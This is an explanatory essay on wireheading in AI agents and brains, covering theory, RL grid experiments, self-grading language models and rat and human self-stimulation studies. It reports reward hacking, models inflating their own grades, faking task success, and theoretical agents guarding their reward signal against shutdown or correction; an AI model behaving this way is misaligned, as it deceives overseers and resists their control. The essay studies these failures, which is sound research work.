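One way around this is to make the agent plan as if it would always be in charge and always have its present goals. Such an agent neither avoids the user nor uses the switches. In the example, it passes the user, has its reward function corrected and gathers diamonds. It behaves much like the ignorant agent. That behavior counted as a defect in the 2016 paper, but it is useful when the designer may need to change the agent's goals. The drawback is that the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

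### The delusion box

Even a realistic agent can cheat if its present goal is to receive a signal. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. A realistic version of the program won't use the bug to replace its utility function, because its future self would then stop trying to win. But their theorem doesn't rule out the program altering the chessboard program to report a win.

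Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this kind of cheating with a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses both an action in the world and a rule for what the box will show it. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents would use the box.

The reward learner uses the box to show itself a reward of 1 forever. A goal-seeking agent, which aims to observe that some goal has been achieved, shows itself the shortest series of observations that would count as achieving it. An agent that aims to predict its observations shows itself something predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for a general AI, though a designer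 who wants it to collect food would still have to give it a reason to do so.

The agent must also be fairly sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes that the agent would get the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

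$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For a forager that earns 1 every ten steps, $\bar r$ is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.53. If a pursuit reward of 0.9 raises its average to 0.91, the threshold rises to about 0.92. Making the pursuit rewarding therefore reduces the temptation to cheat, because the agent has less to gain and more to lose. Some temptation remains because 1 is still more than 0.91, so an agent that is certain of the box will still use it. The reward for cheating isn't limited to 1 in *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration program that includes a maze with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about $10^{16}$.

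### Treating reward as evidence

The most direct solution is to keep the reward signal out of the agent's reach. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that wireheading needs this kind of design, whereas a better-specified reward can fix other kinds of cheating. But it may be hard to keep anything out of a very capable agent's reach, so several researchers have instead tried to remove the agent's motive to tamper with the signal.

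Bill Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world, so that the agent wants the food to be eaten and not merely to receive a signal that it was. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. A more practical difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function in terms of the model, which may be unreadable.

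Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid writing the utility function by having the agent learn it. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function, which it doesn't know. This isn't enough by itself to prevent wireheading, because an agent can also tamper with evidence.

In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It is sure that a neutral position is worth 0, but thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. It could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. The agent would take this reading as proof that losing is good, so it expects a utility of 1 from this plan and prefers it to the neutral position.

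The repair restricts which actions the agent may consider. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will *observe* reward $r$ in state $s$, and let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability, according to its beliefs about the true utility function, that $s$ is really worth $r$. The agent may take an action only if $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that might result. Rigging the sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to observe 1 after losing but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1.

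The restriction works because the agent can no longer expect an action to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction. If $C(u)$ is the probability it now gives to utility function $u$, then its expected probability after seeing the reward is

$$C(u)\,\sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\,C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

because $B$ and $C$ agree, which makes the fraction 1, and the probabilities of the different rewards given $u$ add up to 1. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets, much as someone can learn that there is milk in the fridge by looking, but can't expect the decision to look to put milk there. The value of an action becomes

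$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward is no longer part of the calculation, so rigging it doesn't help. In the chess example, losing is now worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy version with 20 states, where a reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged reward. Under most settings, the restriction left their own agent only states with unrigged rewards to choose from.

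The result depends on several assumptions. The agent takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. The two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the signal is uncorrupted, and it isn't clear how to ensure this outside small examples. At least one action must pass the test. The agent must also not corrupt its sensor by accident. Some corruption would go undetected, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position, but the agent has no incentive to cause it.

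### What does a trained agent want?

These proofs assume an agent with known goals. Researchers would have to discover what goals a trained network has, if any, and they disagree about whether reward would be one of them.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to take control of its reward signal. Their idealised agent has to work out its goal from what it observes. Suppose a designer sends a 1 whenever the walker reaches the food. The walker might conclude that the goal is to reach food, or that the goal is for the signal to read 1. Both conclusions fit everything it has observed. If it rigs the signal and sees a 1, that fits the second conclusion, so no observation can refute that conclusion.

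This argument shows that the agent can't rule out the signal as its goal. Whether it acts on that idea depends on how likely it thinks the idea is, how easily it could rig the signal, and whether it weighs hypotheses about its goal at all.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that most trained networks aren't *reward optimizers*, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Training doesn't automatically produce a reward optimizer, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably responding to rubbish and bins when it got the reward, so those responses become stronger. If it later learns that a button produces the reward, it has no habit of pursuing reward that would make it press the button.

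A more reflective robot might even avoid the button. It could predict that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press it again, and that less rubbish would then end up in the bin. The realistic forager reasons the same way, except that the robot's present goal came from training instead of a designer's definition. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason: they care about particular things, such as their dogs, and wouldn't want to become someone who didn't.

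One objection is that training favours whatever gets the most reward, and a reward optimizer would get a lot. Turner replies that training equally favours networks that pursue anything that coincides with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, a network that seeks red objects does just as well. Some learning algorithms have been proven to end up with the policy that gets the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every option often enough. An agent that never tries the button may never learn how much reward it gives.

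Turner's essay acknowledges that its argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning over a model of future rewards. It excludes AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward by definition, and doesn't analyse language models that developers train on text before applying reinforcement learning. The text they train on already discusses reward, so a thought about reward can occur early in training and be strengthened like any other. Turner has since accepted this point but still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimizer. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs of when that is so.

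Cohen et al. and Turner are therefore partly talking about different agents. An agent that explicitly plans to maximise predicted reward will seek the reward signal if it understands how to get it. Whether a network shaped by training will do the same depends on what it was responding to when it was rewarded.

### Weak and strong drives

An agent could also want reward a little, alongside other things. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a *strong* one, wanting only reward. Nearly all people seem to have something like the weak drive and not the strong one. They want to feel good but also care about other things.

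Byrnes explains this with a model in which a simple process keeps editing an agent's desires. Whenever a reward is better than predicted, the process makes whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable. That may be the reward itself, but it can also be food or friends. The order of learning also matters. A child learns that sweets predict a certain reward. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it equally well. Because the sweets already predict the reward, the prediction error is zero and the process doesn't make the brain signals desirable.

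Even a weak drive to feel satisfied may be enough to make an agent accept the change. Suppose the realistic forager values each meal at 1 and each step on which it feels satisfied at $w$. (The 2016 theorem excludes goals like this because they depend on the change itself.) Refusing the change is worth $9.55(1+w)$, and accepting it and never eating again is worth $100w$. The forager should accept once $w$ is above about 0.11, even though it still values a meal about nine times as much as a step of satisfaction. This is because the change offers satisfaction at every step, while meals come only about once every ten steps.

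Tomasik (2014) gives a different reason to doubt that wireheading will be common. Simple agents don't know how to do it, and agents clever enough to know how should also see that it would defeat their present goals. This argument works for agents with goals about the outside world. It doesn't cover capable agents whose present goal is the signal, or agents with a drive that is weak but still strong enough to change their decision. Tomasik calls the argument speculative and mentions having heard of AI systems that did wirehead.

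### Passive, or on guard?

If an agent satisfies itself directly, it might then do nothing more, or it might work hard to stop anyone from turning off its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues describe both outcomes but leave open when each would happen.

Simple learners illustrate the case for passivity. Tomasik describes a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. It accomplishes little and does not anticipate that someone might remove the bulb. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents similarly relieved their needs and ended their episodes without solving the task.

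Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box has reason to protect its own code. In the second half of their paper, the world can rewrite that code, so the agent could lose its reward. They work through a special case in which the agent either stays as it is or becomes a simpleton that always receives 0. The reward learner gets 1 for as long as its code is intact and 0 afterwards. An agent whose only aim is to survive has the same utility by their definition, so the two agents have the same best policy.

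This agent can also still see the world, because it replaces only its reward. It can program the box and act in the world on the same step, so it loses no reward by protecting itself. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because the box replaces everything they see and they can't watch for threats while using it. A comparison with human drug use therefore suits them better. But even they could secure their position before they start using the box, if they foresee being switched off.

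If protecting itself did mean losing reward, the amount an agent would give up would depend on its discount factor and the risk it faced. Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step but has a 1% chance of being switched off at each one. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth about 50, against 100 if it were safe, and it would give up as many as 34 steps of reward to remove the danger. With a discount factor of 0.9, it wouldn't give up even one. Once the risk is down to one in a million per step, removing the rest is worth only about 0.01 to the agent with the 0.99 discount factor, so it would continue only if further protection took almost no reward away.

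Whether the agent resists intervention also depends on how it values its future afterwards. Suppose its new utility function gives 1 to every history, including those in which people have switched it off or restored its old goals. If it judges the future by that function, it has no reason to prevent either. A hedonistic agent instead judges later steps by the goals it will have then, so restoring the old goals would lower its score and it has a reason to resist. An agent that counts only the reward it receives would also resist being switched off, since it receives nothing afterwards.

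To protect its reward signal, an agent must therefore value only futures in which the signal continues, understand what might interrupt it, and be able to act against the interruption without sacrificing too much. Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently advanced reward learner would meet these conditions. In an article carried by The Decoder, they wrote that deploying one would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent is more likely to be passive if it is simple, impatient, or indifferent to what happens after it is switched off. Selection may also affect which kind of agent people see. When Tomasik asked Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs would wirehead, Schmidhuber answered that those that didn't would be the ones to survive. By the same reasoning, a wireheaded agent that guarded its signal would outlast one that didn't.

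The forager that enjoys looking for food as much as eating falls somewhere between these cases. It has to keep looking to stay satisfied, so it won't sit still, and it has a reason to stop anyone from interrupting the search. But it has no reason to let the search end in a meal.

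## What do artificial agents do when they can satisfy themselves directly?

In most experiments so far, artificial agents that could satisfy themselves directly did their tasks badly or never learned them. In the most detailed study, the agents acted almost at random rather than like addicts, although finishing the task would have earned them more than twice as much reward.

### Reward as relief

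Hunger builds up until an animal eats. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this idea into a reward function. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level called a set point. The *drive*, $D$, measures how far the animal is from its set points, and *homeostatic reward* is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

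$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose hunger is the only need and the drive is its square. A full meal gives a reward of 0.25 if hunger is at 0.5, and 1 if hunger is at 1. A second meal straight after gives no reward, and becoming hungry again gives a negative one. This kind of satisfaction always fades, but the agent can get it again whenever the need returns.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with a discount factor below 1 gets the most homeostatic reward by staying as close as possible to its set points. In discrete steps, the discounted rewards add up to

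$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right)$$

The starting drive, $D_0$, is fixed, so the agent can only do better by keeping its later drive low. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, and the agent has no reason to eat today instead of next week.

The formula also limits the agent's total reward to at most $D_0$, because drive can't be negative. The agent gains nothing by letting a need grow and then relieving it, because the growth subtracts as much reward as the relief adds. This is why some AI safety researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as a safer target than unlimited ones.

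Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a meal will relieve a need, because it can't wait for digestion to find out. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to use a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Saccharin is the opposite case, because it tastes nourishing but relieves no need. Anything that raises the brain's estimate can therefore produce reward, whether or not it helps the body.

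### A button that resets every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer gave artificial agents a way to change their needs directly. The agents had three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, which is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ at the start. Seeing something new lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking up a key or opening a door reduced the corresponding need to zero.

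In both tasks, which were set on small grids, the agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then had to reach a goal in DoorKey, or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor. Finishing gave a further reward of just under 1, with a small deduction for time. The key and the door were on the way to the goal, so the needs should have guided the agent towards finishing.

The agents had seven possible actions, one of which normally did nothing. In some training runs, Metoyer made this action set all three needs to 0. An agent that pressed this "button" on its first step would receive the full 0.75 immediately. Pressing the button is wireheading because it changes the readings the program uses to compute the reward.

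The agents learned by PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. PPO usually rescales its estimates of how well each action turned out so that they have the same spread in every small batch of experience. Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without this rescaling, and with needs that grew by 1/160 or 1/40 per step. A run counted as a success if, near the end of training, the agent finished at least 90% of its attempts.

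| Task | Growth per step | Rescaling | Successful runs without the button | Successful runs with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the button reduced successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. With rescaling on, agents rewarded only for finishing succeeded in 11 of 20 DoorKey runs and all 20 KeyCorridor runs. Slowly growing needs therefore helped agents learn DoorKey, but needs they could reset were worse than no needs at all.

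### Finishing was still the best policy

The hedonistic forager abandoned its goal because the change it was offered gave more reward than eating did. These agents had no such reason to abandon theirs, because an attempt that didn't finish could earn at most 0.75, however often the agent pressed the button. An agent that pressed once and then finished would earn the same 0.75 plus almost 1 more.

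Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. At every growth rate used in training, every layout had a way to finish that earned more than 0.75. At the growth rates where agents had the button, the best route tried on each layout used one or two presses and earned at least 1.46 after discounting. In a version of DoorKey simple enough to compute the best policy exactly, using the button earned only 0.012 more than not using it at the slower growth rate, so a designer who looked only at the best policy would have concluded that the button was harmless.

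The trained DoorKey agents earned between 0.69 and 0.72. They kept their drive very low, averaging 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly ran out of time on most attempts. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17%.

The agents' choices were close to random, so saying that they had learned to wirehead would be an overstatement. Metoyer measured randomness on a scale where 1.95 means that an agent picks all seven actions equally often, and the four DoorKey settings gave medians between 1.84 and 1.94. Every agent pressed the button more than five times per attempt, but an agent choosing at random would press it about 91 times in 640 steps. The agents pressed it on 6 to 10% of steps when the needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% when the needs grew faster, compared with 14% expected by chance.

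Metoyer didn't measure how much a completely random agent would earn, but the formula for discounted relief gives a rough estimate if we ignore relief from new views, keys and doors. With slowly growing needs, a random agent would earn about 0.69. The trained agents earned 0.69 to 0.71, so they gained almost nothing from two million steps of training. With quickly growing needs, a random agent would earn about 0.54 and the trained agents earned 0.70 to 0.72, so they did learn something useful about pressing.

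### Why didn't they learn to finish?

In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. It still ended up failing in 77 of those runs. Only seven of these 77 agents had ever finished as many as 10% of their recent attempts before their success rate fell by half or more, so most had no habit of finishing for the button to displace.

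Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that presses at random already gets most of the available relief. Each press gives its reward immediately, while an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal. The frequent presses then determine how each batch is rescaled, and the occasional success has little influence.

Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the button also failed when rewards weren't rescaled. The button may also have made the milestones nearly worthless. An agent that picks up the key while its need is 0.5 receives a reward of 0.25. If it pressed the button seven steps earlier, its need has grown to only 7/160 at the slower rate, and picking up the key gives it about 0.002. Losing the guidance that needs were meant to provide might be enough to explain the failures on DoorKey without rescaling, since agents rewarded only for finishing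 never learned DoorKey either. But on KeyCorridor, agents succeeded in every run without any guidance from needs and in no run with the button, so the presses must also have interfered with learning in some other way.

### A price on the button

Metoyer next penalized the agent for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and rescaling on. Three of 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 succeeded with a penalty of 0.1 or 1.

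This sharp change makes sense if the agents start by pressing at random. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 91 presses bring a total penalty of 0.91, not much more than the 0.75 of relief they can bring. With a penalty of 0.1, the total is 9.1, which gives the agent a strong reason to change its behavior. Agents with the 0.1 penalty still learned more slowly than agents without a button, and in seven of the runs they kept pressing at least once per attempt.

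In the simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty for pressing it exceeds about 0.011. At 0.01, the best policy would press once and then finish, but the trained agents kept pressing throughout long attempts. The penalty has to be high enough to deter a poor learner, and that may be much higher than what would deter a perfect one. The designer also has to know which action to penalize. That was easy here because the action was a known button, but the designer wouldn't know the action in advance if an agent found its own way of changing its readings.

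### Dropping the key to pick it up again

Even without the button, some agents found a way to satisfy a need repeatedly, which is reward farming rather than wireheading. They dropped the key and picked it up again, or kept opening and closing the door.

In DoorKey with rescaling on, farming was more common when the needs grew faster. It appeared in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, four at 1/60, nine at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Farming was a bad policy even by the agent's own reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents that farmed kept the need to pick something up fairly low, but the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, so total relief was between −1.3 and −1.5 per attempt.

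The cap on relief removed the incentive to farm and limited how much the agents could gain, but it didn't always prevent farming. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every event, agents farmed in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per attempt and collecting a total of 77.

Agents did not farm in every setting. No agent with capped needs farmed when rescaling was off. In KeyCorridor, many agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them stopped, and every run without the button learned the task.

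### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results didn't support nine of them.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| One formula, combining need growth, discounting and the size of the reward, predicts how often agents farm | A lower discount factor should have almost ended farming, but 7 of 10 runs still farmed |
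| Agents rewarded only once per event don't farm | The test for farming labelled all 10 runs as farmers, but replays showed agents prolonging their attempts instead |
| Agents farm because they discover it before they discover the goal | Starting them in the goal room early in training left 10 of 20 farming, against 9 of 20 otherwise |
| Larger relief rewards cause more farming, and rescaling removes this effect | No agent farmed without rescaling, whatever the size of the reward |
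| Needs that grow back make agents learn faster | Agents whose needs didn't grow back learned slightly sooner |
| Rescaling leads more agents to press the button repeatedly | All of them pressed it repeatedly with or without rescaling |
| At a price of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail | All 20 runs succeeded |
| Agents also farm in KeyCorridor | None did so by the end of training |
| With the button, many agents partly learn to finish and then get worse | Only 7 of 77 did |

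The result about needs that grow back matters most for reward redesign. It suggests that DoorKey agents learned well without the button because they were rewarded for reaching the key and the door, and that recurring dissatisfaction added nothing. In another test, agents with only the need for new views did worse than agents with a simple novelty bonus.

The evidence comes from two small grids and a single learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, although this could easily matter for agents that ended up nearly random. The button was always within reach. The calculations showing that finishing was the best policy came after the experiments, and a programming fault kept the agents' reward from registering door openings during the first attempts of each run. The difference between 2 and 71 successful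 runs is too large to be chance, but a different algorithm might well have coped with the button.

### The drug in the game of Snake

An earlier experiment offered agents a quick reward that harmed them later. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a "drug" to Snake, a game in which a snake grows longer as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A seed gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one square. A drug gave $k$ times as much reward but lengthened the snake by $u$ squares, which made it harder to stay alive afterwards.

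They call a policy addictive if it chooses the drug for its immediate reward despite being worse off later. They derive a condition that is meant to guarantee this on an $n \times n$ board with a snake of starting length $L_0$:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

Their board was eight squares wide and the snake started with a length of 4, so the right side of the condition is 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, $k$ would have to be above 55 to meet it. Behzadan and colleagues tried 1.5 and 6. They say that 6 meets the condition, but it makes the left side only about 5.6, so their experiments didn't test the condition.

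Agents that could earn reward from drugs scored lower than agents for which drugs were worthless, even though the scores included the reward from drugs. But they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference wasn't significant. "Addiction" is also a strong word for what the drugs did to these agents. Behzadan and colleagues started from a model of cocaine addiction in which the drug produces a prediction error that learning can never cancel, but their agents received only a larger ordinary reward, whose value they could learn. The designers had chosen to give that reward for an event in the game, so the experiment is closer to a case of badly chosen reward than to wireheading.

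### Language models that grade themselves

A language model can easily satisfy itself if its reward is the grade it gives its own work. David Africa and Hans Ting tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* with Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. The researchers scored the summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary.

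The models trained under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between their results comes from letting the grade control the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it graded itself, while its external score stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, it scored about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its external scores by about 0.92 when the grades controlled the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grades controlled the reward, perhaps because it is harder to be vague about whether a review is positive.

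Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and high grades as two separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that when the grade is the whole reward, a correct answer graded 1 earns as much as a wrong answer graded 1. Training then favors neither, so an ability the model already has may survive. In the grid experiments, by contrast, finishing still earned a reward, but the agents failed to learn to finish.

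Several 2026 experiments trained models on subtler kinds of self-approval. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for being confident, or for giving the answer most of their attempts agreed on. Early in training, rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even when the researchers combined the most stable settings from an extensive search, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

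The reason is that agreement strengthens whatever answer is already most common. If a share $p$ of the model's attempts give that answer, then the best policy for the next round gives it a share of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. (Real training moves only part of the way each round.) The formula doesn't include whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 maths problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence, it switched between a right and a wrong answer on only three of them. On the other 22, it became more certain of what it already believed.

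The form of self-approval also affected how the models failed. Models rewarded for the probability of the whole answer wrote very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Models rewarded for their average certainty about each word repeated themselves, because repeated words are easy to predict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that training on confidence or agreement eventually failed in nearly every model it tested. The exception was a model specialised in maths, which stayed stable when rewarded for agreement but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence.

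Checking a few answers may be enough to prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that evaluated its own solutions eventually learned to write wrong ones that it would approve. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts stabilised training. Cheng and colleagues similarly prevented a collapse by checking the final answers to 10% of problems.

Models may also satisfy themselves directly without any training on the reward. In one game that Çağatan and Zhao adapted for language models, the goal is to water tomatoes, but there is also a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of about 13 but scored only about 3 on a hidden measure of real watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5 on both. As in the boat race, the prompts didn't explain the goal, so this is weak evidence of deliberate cheating.

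### Would a satisfied agent stop finishing?

These studies provide good evidence that easy satisfaction can prevent an agent from learning to finish, but much less evidence that it can stop an agent that already finishes reliably. Metoyer's agents had the button from the beginning of training, so none had learned the task before getting it. The language models of He and colleagues did lose accuracy they had gained, but their reward no longer depended on being right. An adult with established goals who finds an easy source of pleasure is closer to the untested case. The obvious next experiment is to train an agent until it finishes every time and only then add the button.

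None of the studies measured felt satisfaction. In the grids, "satisfied" means that three numbers are close to 0, and an agent that wanders around pressing buttons nearly at random scores as highly satisfied by that measure.

Experiments on language models come closer to the question, because researchers can change a model's internal state without telling it by *steering*, or adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered the model OLMo-2-32B in positive or negative directions and gave it tools to remove the steering or add positive steering. When the steering was at full strength, the model removed negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4 to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random patterns. But it rarely added positive steering, doing so in 13.5% of conversations when it was already steered positively and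 10% when it wasn't steered at all, a difference that could easily be chance.

The model seems to avoid a bad state without craving a good one. Yet in one conversation it removed the steering while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Training shapes what models say about themselves, so this denial isn't good evidence about whether it felt anything. Its use of the tool isn't good evidence either. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) uses the term *functional welfare* for states that affect behaviour much as welfare would, and treats them as important for safety whether or not they matter morally. Its two tests are whether several measures of such a state agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A state that passed both tests might still not be felt.

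An agent that presses a button may not be trying to get relief. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) identified a pattern that language models use to represent pain, and used it to steer models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Depending on the test, the steered or specially trained models chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering. They pressed these buttons even when doing so offered them nothing, and when one of the models had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mostly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm.

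## Can pleasure be raised in a brain without weakening drive?

Raising pleasure need not weaken drive, because the brain seems to produce the two through partly separate processes. Drive here means motivation, not Keramati and Gutkin's measure of unmet need. In rats, opioids at a few tiny sites in the brain make sugar more pleasant and also make the animals eat more. The human evidence is thinner, mostly from questionnaires and single patients. In the most famous experiments, rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, but these are better evidence about motivation than about pleasure.

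### Rats at the lever

James Olds first noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where its brain had last been stimulated. The rat was roaming an open enclosure, and Olds used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed continually even though they received only brief pulses of current. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that they learned to press about as readily as for natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

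Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with locating pleasure in the brain. The title of their paper mentions only reinforcement, a term that means the rats did more of whatever produced the current. They might have done so because the current felt good, or because each pulse created an urge for another.

Popular accounts often merge several experiments into a story about one rat that pressed a lever until it died. The highest rates come from Olds's later work. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook page, cites his 1956 report that rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and that some continued for 24 hours without rest. The rats' response also depended heavily on the electrode's position. In one early survey of 76 sites, rats stimulated themselves at 36, avoided the current at 11 and showed neither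 reaction at the other 29.

The starving rats come from a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague named Lindy. Their rats could eat during only one hour a day, when one lever gave food and another gave brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on the stimulation lever that they ate too little to maintain their weight, while rats with septal electrodes mostly ate enough. This result depended on the time limit. When Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats round-the-clock access to food and stimulation, they still took breaks to eat and sleep.

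Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment is nevertheless good evidence that direct stimulation can displace a goal an animal needs to reach. Food loses its effect as the animal fills up, but the current doesn't, so a hungry rat with one hour to spend never loses interest in the stimulation lever.

### Patients with their own switch

People can describe what brain stimulation feels like, and they don't always describe pleasure. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave two patients control of electrodes in their own brains and reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that they stimulated some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One man, who had narcolepsy, used a septal electrode to keep himself awake. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he couldn't reach it. The other, who had epilepsy, most often stimulated a site in the thalamus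 that made him irritable. It almost brought back a memory, and he kept stimulating the site to try to recall it.

Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes Heath's test of whether brain stimulation would encourage B-19 to have sex with a female prostitute. B-19 pressed the stimulation button more than a thousand times in some three-hour sessions and protested when the staff disconnected him. He reported pleasure, but also a compulsion to masturbate that the sessions did not satisfy. Heath's account of his patient's feelings deserves some suspicion, because the study is notorious as an attempt at conversion therapy and Heath wanted it to succeed.

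The clearest human case of neglect arose by accident from a treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in the right side of her thalamus. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, especially at 75% of its maximum strength with short bursts at full strength. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger.

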